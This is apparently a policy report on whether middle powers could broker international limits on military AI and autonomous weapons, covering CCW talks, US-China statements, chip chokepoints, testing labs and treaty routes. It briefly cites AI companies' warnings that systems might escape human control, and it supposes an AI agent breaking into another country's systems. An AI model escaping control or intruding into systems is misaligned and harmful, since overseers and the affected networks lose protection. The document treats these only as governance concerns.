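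President Cyril Ramaphosa made a more ambitious proposal at the BRICS summit in New Delhi in September 2026. He wanted the group to set up an international mechanism for evaluating AI independently, with principles of human control and compulsory reports of serious incidents (SAnews, *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He cited warnings from AI companies that their systems might escape human control or help people develop biological weapons. Nine days later South Africa's UN ambassador, Mxolisi Sizo Nkosi, said that the General Assembly should commit to a global framework for AI (Molobela, *SA calls for global guardrails on artificial intelligence at UNGA81*, 2026).

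Ramaphosa's plan resembles Tran's idea that middle powers could act as certifiers. But Washington is unlikely to accept evaluations from a body founded by a group that includes Russia and China. The plan also concerns AI in general, and the armed forces of BRICS members would probably keep their own systems out of it.

### Trouble with Washington

Relations between South Africa and the United States collapsed in 2025. In February President Trump cut off aid, citing a South African land law and the country's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice. The United States expelled the South African ambassador in March and imposed a 30 per cent tariff in August. It then boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and Trump said South Africa would not be invited to the next one, which the United States would host. As late as September 2026, South Africa's state news agency carried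 an ambassador's appeal for dialogue to restore relations.

South Africa's ties with Moscow and Beijing add to American suspicion. In February 2023 its navy exercised with Russian and Chinese warships, around the first anniversary of the invasion of Ukraine. That May the American ambassador accused South Africa of loading weapons onto a Russian ship, though an inquiry appointed by Ramaphosa found no evidence of this.

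South Africa does not follow Russia and China on every subject. South Africa (2025) told the First Committee that arguments for nuclear deterrence amount to arguments for proliferation, a criticism that applies to Russia and China as much as to the United States. But the same speech mentioned the war in Ukraine without naming Russia, while condemning the "unprovoked" attacks on Iran's nuclear sites and urging governments to put pressure on Israel. Many governments share these views, but they make a mediator less acceptable to Washington.

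South Africa therefore has less to offer as a mediator between the great powers than in any other role. It had a better chance of mediating in 1995, when Washington wanted the NPT extended and had good relations with Nelson Mandela's new government.

### Sierra Leone, Nigeria and Kenya

Sierra Leone has done more than South Africa to lead on autonomous weapons. In April 2024 it hosted a West African conference on the subject. President Julius Maada Bio opened the conference by calling for an international legal instrument, according to Article 36's *Sierra Leone Regional Conference*. The participating states promised to support urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. Although Sierra Leone is a small state with few diplomats, it also signed Brazil's statement and co-sponsored the 2026 resolution.

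Nigeria has the largest population in Africa and a long record in disarmament, going back to the Geneva committee of 1962. It supports negotiations and signed Brazil's statement, but it has never ratified the CCW. It therefore attends the expert group as an observer and has no say when the parties decide by consensus. If the talks moved elsewhere, Nigeria could take part fully.

Kenya is better placed than South Africa to work with the West. It co-hosted the 2024 military AI summit in Seoul, and the United States designated it a major non-NATO ally the same year. By 2026, however, neither the United States nor China was signing the summits' documents.

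African states would have more influence behind a common position. allAfrica reports that the African Union's Peace and Security Council asked for one on AI in 2025. Unanimity may be difficult, since Burundi voted against Austria's resolution in December 2025 and abstained the following October, when the Republic of Congo also abstained. South Africa now has a seat on the council, and helping to write the common position would probably do more good than speaking again in Geneva.

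### Inspectors and customers

Ramaphosa also has experience of inspecting weapons. In 2000, when he was a businessman, the Irish Republican Army let him and Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, visit some of its secret arms dumps. They kept the locations secret, reported that they would detect any use of the weapons, and returned twice over the next year to check. Altmann's "trusted intermediary" would do a similar job with recordings of drone attacks. But Ramaphosa went as an individual, and both sides in that peace process wanted the inspections to succeed.

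South Africa could also try to influence African governments' weapons purchases. Drones killed more than 1,630 civilians in Sudan between January and October 2026, according to UN figures cited by allAfrica, although these deaths do not show that any drone chose its own targets. allAfrica suggests that buyers should make suppliers disclose a weapon's targeting functions and test results, and reassess the weapon after each software change. Buyers could press for these terms because exporters need their customers' approval, unlike armies that write their own software.

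South Africa is well suited to drafting such conditions because it both makes and imports weapons and has presided over the Arms Trade Treaty. If a few large African buyers adopted the same terms, manufacturers in countries such as Turkey and China would have a commercial reason to explain how their drones choose targets. The terms would not bind the American or Russian armed forces, and a government at war might buy from the least demanding supplier.

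## Do the United States and China need a broker, and what leverage would one have?

India, Brazil and South Africa could broker an agreement between Washington and Beijing only if the two governments could not reach one themselves. Presidents Trump and Xi already meet directly. They met in May, September and November 2026 and are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also settled the 1963 test ban directly, in Moscow, without the non-aligned states. But the American and Chinese governments have put very little about weapons in writing, and their accounts of the same meeting do not always match.

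### What Washington and Beijing have published

| Meeting | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same sentence |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "SI" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on "AI" and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A minister says humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | AI must stay under human control, with no mention of military use |

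The Lima statement by Presidents Biden and Xi is still the clearest thing the two governments have said about military AI, though each published it only in its own account of the meeting. Both governments also wrote in their accounts that the two countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which does not rule out anything specific.

The September 2026 agreement was about AI in general. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), promises an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. It uses "super intelligence" (SI), the Trump administration's name for all artificial intelligence. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese list of results in Xinhua's *China and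 the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses "AI" throughout.

Neither text mentions autonomous weapons or targeting software. Under a separate item in the Chinese list, the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, calls the Chinese statement "light on details". The incident channel may still be useful. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

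The Shenzhen understanding on military AI rests on a television interview that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave to CNBC the day after the leaders met. He said they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from either government contains this agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. In Xinhua's Korean report, Trump calls for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Neither mentions armed forces. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained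 how the understanding would work.

American officials have previously described agreements with China that Beijing did not confirm. After the May summit, the White House claimed that both leaders wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and agreed that Iran could not have any, but Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. By September, the Chinese list did include a milder sentence saying Iran should "honor its commitment" not to develop nuclear weapons. A Chinese text on military AI may therefore still appear, probably with softer wording than Bessent's.

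Even a signed version of what Bessent described would not restrict most military uses of AI. It would cover only "major" operations, and a single drone attack on a truck is not one. A general who approved an offensive would count as "involved" even if software then picked every target. The Dutch chairman's rolling text had gone further, with a provision that commanders limit the area, duration and targets of each operation.

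### China's position on autonomous weapons

China sounds much closer than the United States to the states that want a treaty. In April 2018 it told the CCW's expert group that it wanted a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban should apply only to use, so governments could go on developing and making the weapons. China has since said it would support a binding instrument once conditions are ripe.

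The ban would cover very little, because China defines the weapon so narrowly. A paper it submitted that month lists five basic characteristics:

- The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
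- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Analysts generally read the list as covering only weapons with all five characteristics. Few armies would want such a weapon because it would be as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The Israeli Harpy, a radar-hunting drone that China bought in the 1990s, falls outside the list because it does not attack regardless of target and does not learn. In 2022 China made the distinction explicit by calling weapons with the five characteristics "unacceptable" and other autonomous weapons "acceptable" if they stay under human control, which includes the ability to suspend them at any time.

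The American position is almost the reverse. The Pentagon's 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon broadly, as one that selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator, but permits such weapons after senior officials review them. The United States opposes a treaty. A protocol that combined the American definition with China's willingness to ban would be close to what Austria wants, while one that used China's definition would constrain states very little.

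China joined the consensus in September 2026 on a definition much wider than its own. This may be a real change, or Beijing may have given up nothing, since the group's report restricts these weapons only weakly. China abstained on Austria's first resolution in 2023, and according to accounts of the November conference, the United States and Russia blocked a treaty mandate. Beijing can support a ban in principle without being bound by one as long as Washington and Moscow block negotiations. A broker could test whether China's position has changed by asking if it would extend the ban it supports to weapons that meet the new definition and attack people.

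Trump and Xi disagree more openly about rules for AI in general than about weapons. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. On weapons, neither government is asking for anything the other refuses to give. A mediator would have little to settle, so a middle power that wants limits would need leverage to get them.

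### How buying AI weakens a broker

Most middle powers buy their AI models, chips and cloud services from American companies, and some buy from Chinese ones. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) gives a recent example of how they can lose access. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreigners from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everybody, including users in allied countries, until Washington lifted the controls.

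Middle powers are unlikely to end their dependence on foreign AI technology soon. Brookings reports that private AI investment in 2025 approached $286 billion in the United States, compared with a reported $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure omits much of the government's spending. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, while the European Union's programme for AI "gigafactories" offers up to €10 billion of public money. Even projects meant to make a country independent rely on foreign parts. Noetra, a Japanese venture developing AI for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which are subject to American export law.

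Armed forces have the same problem. Gupta (2026) says in the Tech Policy Press article *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that 90 per cent of India's AI computing runs on American servers. India's national AI programme has installed more than 38,000 processors, all of them foreign. South Korea has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI, but its national model project runs on Nvidia chips. Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", by which a supplier slows a service or makes it less accurate while denying that it has done so. An army might not notice until its targeting system failed.

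Dependence would also limit a broker's ability to check what others are doing. During the war with Iran in 2026, the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of the conflict area at the White House's request. A middle power that relied on commercial images to investigate an alleged breach could lose its evidence when it accused the United States or one of its friends.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) accepts that dependence is unavoidable and sets out four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two powers, share control with other countries, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. Hedging looks best for a mediator, because neither power could cut off all its supplies. Specialising might give a state something to bargain with. Aligning gives it better access to one power's technology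 but probably makes the other suspicious.

Middle powers may also find it harder to hedge. Pax Silica is an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains, and its 24 signatories include India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August 2026 on a draft State Department letter telling governments that Pax Silica is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese organisation for AI cooperation with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover a testing body set up by middle powers. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send it.

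Dependence on Chinese AI is different because many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work. A government that has downloaded them can keep using them whatever Beijing decides, though it would still need chips and, eventually, newer models. Chinese AI sold as an online service gives Beijing more control, and Gupta notes that Chinese law obliges companies to cooperate with state security.

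None of these studies shows that a supplier has ever threatened to cut off AI to change a government's position on weapons. In October 2026, 163 states voted for Austria's resolution, which the United States had opposed the year before, and many of them presumably use American AI. Brazil kept leading its joint statement after Trump raised tariffs. But those acts did Washington almost no harm. Dependence on American AI would matter more if a middle power asked the United States to give up a weapon and had to consider what it might lose in return.

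### Testing for both sides

If trusted middle states certified AI, as Tran suggests, their expertise would give them influence. Suppose the United States and China each wanted to know that the other's nuclear warning software never presents a false alarm as a confirmed attack. They would agree on a test, perhaps a set of invented sensor readings, some resembling the 1979 training tape. Each would submit its software to a laboratory in a third country, which would run the test and report only whether the software passed.

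Submitting software for testing is the weakest step, because armies guard it and can change it after a test. China would also not trust a laboratory that rented American servers, because a US law, the CLOUD Act, lets American authorities demand data that US companies hold anywhere in the world. The laboratory could instead use its own offline computers, even ones with Nvidia chips, which would protect the software from a legal demand to a cloud company but perhaps not from spies.

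The September incident channel suggests a smaller job for a broker that both governments might want done. If an AI agent running on servers in one country broke into a system in the other, the victim would want to know whether a government had ordered it. An outside laboratory could study the records and give an opinion, so neither government would have to take the other's word. But the records would reveal weaknesses in the victim's network. Governments might agree to share them after an attack on a hospital, but probably not after one on a military headquarters.

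### Chokepoints in the chip industry

Three middle powers control supplies that the AI industry cannot easily replace. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI processors. Japanese companies dominate the supply of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers use, and make many of the world's silicon wafers.

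A government in such a position could refuse export licences until a foreign government accepted limits on military AI. Existing factories would keep running for a while but could not expand, and without memory or coatings they would eventually have to cut production.

The three governments have already used most of their leverage over China, on Washington's behalf. They cannot threaten to withhold products that China is already barred from buying. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an extreme-ultraviolet machine to a Chinese customer, but under American pressure it did not renew the licence in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan also restricted some older equipment. American rules have limited sales of advanced memory to China since December 2024. The Dutch could instead offer to allow sales if Beijing accepted limits, but the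 United States could forbid the deal because ASML's machines contain American technology, including a light source made in San Diego.

That leaves the United States as the main target, but it is also these countries' military protector. According to Brookings, even a cautious middle-power effort might lead Washington to attach conditions to processor sales, tighten cloud contracts or use security ties to discourage members. Brookings advises against using chokepoints to apply pressure at all. Threatening the United States would also hurt Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design.

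China can retaliate too. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of some decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers warned within weeks that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

A successful embargo would also do little about the weapons that governments are discussing in Geneva. It would slow the construction of data centres that run large models, which matter for intelligence and targeting support, but a drone that recognises trucks can use an ordinary chip from an older factory.

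### A coalition with trade restrictions

The most ambitious proposal concerns superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori et al., 2025) proposes that middle powers sign an agreement not to develop it, accept checks on their own work, and restrict trade with countries that stay outside. Each new member would increase the economic pressure on those countries, until the coalition was large enough to deter even the United States or China from going ahead alone. Andrea Miotti, one of the paper's co-authors, runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

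Trade restrictions have helped build a treaty before. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, barred its members from trading in those chemicals with countries outside it. Governments that wanted to keep buying or selling them therefore had a reason to join. But the United States, one of the largest producers of the chemicals, backed that treaty from the start.

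The coalition plan is weakest at the start, when the first members would have to restrict trade with the countries that supply their AI, before the coalition had enough members to do those countries much harm. Gupta quotes an estimate that the United States and China have 90 per cent of the world's computing power. Each government would do better to wait for others to go first. The plan would make more sense if Europe, Japan and South Korea all joined at the start, but South Korea would not even support a treaty on autonomous weapons in November.

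An agreement of this kind would also do little about military AI, because a member could stop all work on superintelligence and still build autonomous drones. The American habit of calling every AI system "super intelligence" would make it harder to explain in Washington what the agreement covers.

Buyers might achieve more with contract conditions than with trade bans. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year, and AI companies want some of that money. Gupta proposes that governments buying military AI require suppliers not to withdraw it during a war and to disclose changes in its performance. Buyers could also require targeting software to record which person approved each attack.

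A supplier might accept such terms only for its own government to object. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company tried to stop the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI, another American company, took over the work within hours. AI companies may now be reluctant to promise foreign customers anything that Washington might dislike.

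### Are allied technology states the best-placed brokers?

The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have better laboratories for this purpose than India, Brazil or South Africa, and they make things that both the United States and China want. The Netherlands and South Korea have also done much of the diplomatic work on military AI. On technical ability alone, these three countries would be the natural brokers.

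The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are American allies, which matters more for some brokering jobs than for others. China did not need to trust the Dutch chairman of the expert group, because it could read every draft and block any result. But it would have to trust a Dutch or Korean testing laboratory, since only the laboratory's staff would see the American software. Beijing sees the Dutch government as an enforcer of American limits on Chinese industry. Japan and South Korea host American troops and resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in November, so the states that want a treaty also have reason to doubt them.

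A state that used a chokepoint to pressure either power could hardly go on testing that power's software. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would therefore have to choose between applying pressure and keeping the trust of both powers. Trust seems the better choice, because they have already used most of their leverage over China and are unlikely to threaten the United States.

They could share the work with a country that is not an American ally, much as the Swedish-led group of seismic experts included scientists from both blocs and from countries outside them. A laboratory with Korean engineers and Brazilian directors, open to American and Chinese observers, might reassure Beijing. India would bring more engineers than Brazil, but it has joined Pax Silica and regards China as a military rival.

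Kazakhstan is one of the few states in both powers' AI groups, having signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration and joined the Chinese-led organisation. It gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union, and it signed Brazil's statement on autonomous weapons. It lacks the technical capacity to test anyone's software, but it could host people who can. Under the State Department's draft letter, it would have to leave one of the two groups.

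## Which routes to an agreement are open before 2028?

A broker can work through the CCW's expert group, which has two more years to draft a text on autonomous weapons, or pursue one of three other routes. A majority in the UN General Assembly could order negotiations, willing governments could open their own, or governments could settle for a voluntary code.

| Route | Who calls it | How it decides | Earliest result | Who would join | What is lost |
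|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW expert group | The 128 parties, who already have | Consensus | 2028 | Possibly everyone, including the main powers | Probably any firm limit |
| General Assembly conference | A majority of UN members | Vote | Mid-2028 | Most states that want a treaty | The main military powers |
| Free-standing process | Any willing government | By rules the hosts set | Mid-2028 | Perhaps 50 to 100 states | The main powers and the UN's authority |
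| Voluntary code | A summit host, such as Britain in 2027 | Consensus in the G20 | 2027 | Possibly the main powers | Legal force, and probably weapons as a subject |

### Two more years in the CCW

The expert group meets in March and in August–September 2027, and the CCW's parties will decide in 2028 what to do with the group's text. The United States, Russia, China and India have all accepted this route, but each can reject the result.

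Human Rights Watch (2022) blamed the forum's poor record on its parties' lack of common purpose, consensus decision-making, lack of deadlines and threats to exclude participants. The November mandate sets a deadline but doesn't address the other three problems. The conference president, Julien Thöni, said the talks should flesh out "which weapons can be forbidden" and which can only be regulated, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Russia had objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in the mandate, so the group may dispute even this outline when it meets.

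Article 8 of the convention also lets a majority of parties start negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that any party can send the UN secretary-general a written proposal for a new protocol. The secretary-general then asks every party for its view. If 65 agree, the UN convenes a conference open to all states, including those outside the CCW.

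The 70 parties ready to negotiate in September are five more than the clause requires, but France and Germany have since wavered. If six of the 70 preferred to wait for the expert group, the proposal would fail. The conference might also run into the consensus rule again. Under Article 8, it must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention, and the 1980 conference that wrote the convention worked by consensus. Supporters of voting would have to win that legal argument before they could discuss any weapon.

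### A conference ordered by the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the General Assembly, and a majority there can move quickly. Negotiators adopted the nuclear ban treaty less than nine months after the First Committee backed talks. A similar vote in the autumn of 2027 could lead to a treaty on autonomous weapons by the middle of 2028.

The General Assembly probably has enough votes to start negotiations at a conference that decides by vote. If all 193 members voted for or against, 97 votes would be enough, and abstentions would lower the number. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument during the November conference. The 163 votes for Austria's resolution in October are a poor guide, because governments voting on that yearly resolution have never had to choose between the CCW and a conference that decides by vote.

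The Assembly can also adopt a text that a veto has blocked elsewhere, as it did with the nuclear test ban in 1996. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on arms sales at a conference that worked by consensus. Within a week the Assembly had adopted it by 154 votes to 3. But the United States voted for that treaty, and Russia and China only abstained. Sponsors could do the same in 2028 if the expert group produced a strong text and one or two governments objected. If the objectors are the United States and Russia, they will have had two years to weaken the text, so the group is unlikely to produce a strong one.

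### Counting a free-standing coalition

After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about limiting AI weapons would have to do it outside the CCW. When the 2021 review conference failed, UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, had already written that an external process was "now likely", pointing to calls for new law from Austria and New Zealand. Five years later those two governments were still asking the CCW for a mandate.

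Canada's landmine treaty took 14 months from invitation to signing ceremony, and Norway's cluster-munition treaty took 25. On a similar schedule, a government that sent out invitations in March 2027 could expect a treaty between May 2028 and the spring of 2029, no sooner than the CCW is due to decide.

Whether enough states would join depends on how many the treaty needs.

| Treaty | Signatures at opening | Ratifications needed | Time from opening to entry into force |
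|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | 122 | 40 | 15 months |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | 94 | 30 | 20 months |
| Nuclear ban, 2017 | About 50 | 50 | 40 months |

Some of the 98 states are merely open to a binding protocol. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) cites a Swiss report that gives a similar figure, nearly 100. Neither figure shows how many governments would join talks outside the CCW, so any number subtracted for those that would not is an assumption.

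Brazil's joint statement offers the best clue to how many states would negotiate outside the CCW. Its signatories said they were ready for negotiations "within the CCW", according to Automated Decision Research. The 14 NATO members that signed the 2025 version are the governments most likely to want the United States to take part. If they refused to negotiate elsewhere, 84 states would be left. If all 47 states on the latest version refused, which is the most pessimistic assumption, 51 would be left.

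Signing is quicker than ratifying. The landmine treaty reached its required 40 ratifications after nine months and the cluster-munition treaty its required 30 after fourteen, in both cases about a third of the number of states that signed at the opening. If 98 states signed a military AI treaty, a third would be 33, enough for a threshold of 30 but not 40. If 84 signed, a third would be 28, which would only delay reaching 30. If 51 signed, nearly three fifths of them would have to ratify to reach 30, and the nuclear ban took about three years to reach that share.

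So the coalition is large enough for a treaty that needs 30 ratifications even without the 47 states, though the treaty might then not take effect until the early 2030s. Losing all 47 is unrealistic, because they include Norway, which has already moved talks on one weapon out of the CCW. Pakistan, also among the 47, is a more doubtful case, because it stayed out of both the landmine and the cluster-munition treaties and would probably want India to be bound as well.

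A free-standing conference might also gain members. In August, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had at some time supported a binding instrument, 32 more than in November. Some of these, such as Nigeria, have no vote in the CCW.

### Who would send the invitations?

Austria is the most likely convener. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, its foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, called the result disappointing the day after the conference and said it did not reflect the urgency of the problem. She promised to keep working for rules but did not announce a conference.

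On 30 November the foreign affairs committee of Austria's lower house unanimously asked Foreign Minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger to keep pressing for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that select targets and use force without human control. APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026) reports that all five parties supported the motion, including the far-right Freedom Party. A change of government would therefore probably not end the campaign. Meinl-Reisinger replied that she already treated the subject as a core theme of Austrian foreign policy.

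The motion instructs her to work through multilateral bodies, "especially" the United Nations, and to seek a common position among EU members. The emphasis on the UN fits a General Assembly vote better than a conference in Vienna. Seeking a common EU position could slow her down, since France and Germany would want a weaker text. The Greens also proposed a national law against fully autonomous weapons, arguing that Austria would be more credible if it went first. A member of the governing People's Party objected to Austria acting alone, and the committee left the law out.

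The other natural hosts are Austria's partners in the October proposal: Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Brazil's Frederico Meyer sounded patient after the conference. Switzerland, whose diplomat presided, welcomed the new mandate and is unlikely to undermine it in its first year. Governments and campaigners are already working together much as they did before the landmine ban. In September six governments sponsored a forum in New York with the UN human rights office and the ICRC, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The speakers there asked for negotiations to begin in the CCW.

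### Britain's Manchester Compact

A voluntary code is the only one of these routes that could produce an agreed text in 2027. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 that year, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
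- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement concerns AI that could improve itself without human direction, and does not mention weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham plans to seek international agreement before introducing a British AI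 law, so Britain will be asking other countries to accept rules that it has not yet put into its own law.

The G20's members include the United States, China and Russia as well as India, Brazil and South Africa. If they applied the first guardrail to armed forces, an army would need to be able to stop a drone after launch, which goes further than India accepts. They probably won't, because the group works by consensus and the European Union's AI law exempts military systems. The compact might still affect some military software indirectly, because the institute tests models from companies that also supply armed forces.

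Burnham has pitched Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Britain has a good claim to be the expert sort of broker on AI safety in general, and Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries. Its claim is weak on autonomous weapons, because it was among the governments that resisted binding rules in November.

### Should a narrower agreement come first?

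The CCW has produced an early, narrow ban before. In 1995 its parties adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia, China and India all joined it. The protocol did not ban range-finders or other military lasers, and no army depended on the kind it banned.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would follow the same approach. Human Rights Watch proposed one in 2022 as part of a wider treaty, and Stop Killer Robots complains that the expert group has never addressed such a ban. The ICRC, in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), argues that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike. That uncertainty is worst when the target is a person, who may be a civilian or trying to surrender.

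The ban would exempt missile defences and radar-hunting drones, so India could keep its Harpy drones. A gun that fires by itself at anyone who comes near is morally hard to distinguish from a mine, so the ban would also build on a principle the 162 members of the landmine treaty have already accepted, that a device should not explode because somebody walks past.

The military objections are stronger than they were for lasers. Soldiers in Ukraine often move on foot in small groups, and both sides want drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts the radio link. South Korea has tested sentry guns for its northern border. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a drone that attacks a truck full of soldiers is targeting the truck or the soldiers. If it is targeting the truck, the ban would protect people only when they are on foot.

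A pledge of human control over nuclear launch would be easier to write and would need no ratification. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India, have already said that humans would make any launch decision. The other four are Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Israel does not admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly sign. Russia matters most. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders, though by most accounts duty officers still had to act before it launched anything. A joint statement by the five states that already agree would at least combine their separate promises into one text, which others could sign later, but it would not settle how much of the warning system a machine may run.

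The 1963 test ban is a reason for caution about narrow agreements. It ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but testing continued. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could likewise remove the most disturbing part of the problem and make the rest seem less urgent. But in 1963 the choice was between a partial ban and no ban, and governments that want limits on autonomous weapons may well face the same choice in 2028.

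### Would a treaty without the main developers be empty?

One argument against a treaty without the main developers of autonomous weapons is that it would change little. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey all make or are developing weapons with some autonomy, and none of them seems ready to sign a strong treaty. Most of the states that would sign would be promising not to do things they could not do anyway, and the fighting in Ukraine would go on as before. A treaty might even make matters worse if it gave the developers an excuse to abandon the CCW.

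Supporters reply that a treaty sets a standard other states can join later, and that without a text, a government that changes its mind has nothing to sign. Their best example is the NPT. France and China stayed out for more than twenty years, then joined in 1992 on terms they had not written. China also joined the arms trade treaty in 2020, after abstaining in the 2013 vote on it.

The landmine and cluster-munition treaties are less encouraging, since neither has attracted a major military power and their effect on countries that haven't joined is hard to show. The United States and the Soviet Union backed the NPT from the start, but an autonomous weapons treaty would not have such backing. Britain and Germany, which signed the cluster-munition treaty after pressing for exemptions, may be a better comparison.

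So the states whose membership matters most are those in the middle, which can build or buy autonomous weapons and have some reason to want them. If Germany joined, or Ukraine after the war, the treaty would restrain real arsenals, and its rules on human control would become part of how NATO armies plan operations together. If only states like Austria and Panama joined, it would look more like the nuclear ban. Conveners will be tempted to soften the text to bring Germany in. The cluster-munition talks suggest a limit to how far they should go, since the exemption that suited Germany was narrow and left the central ban intact.
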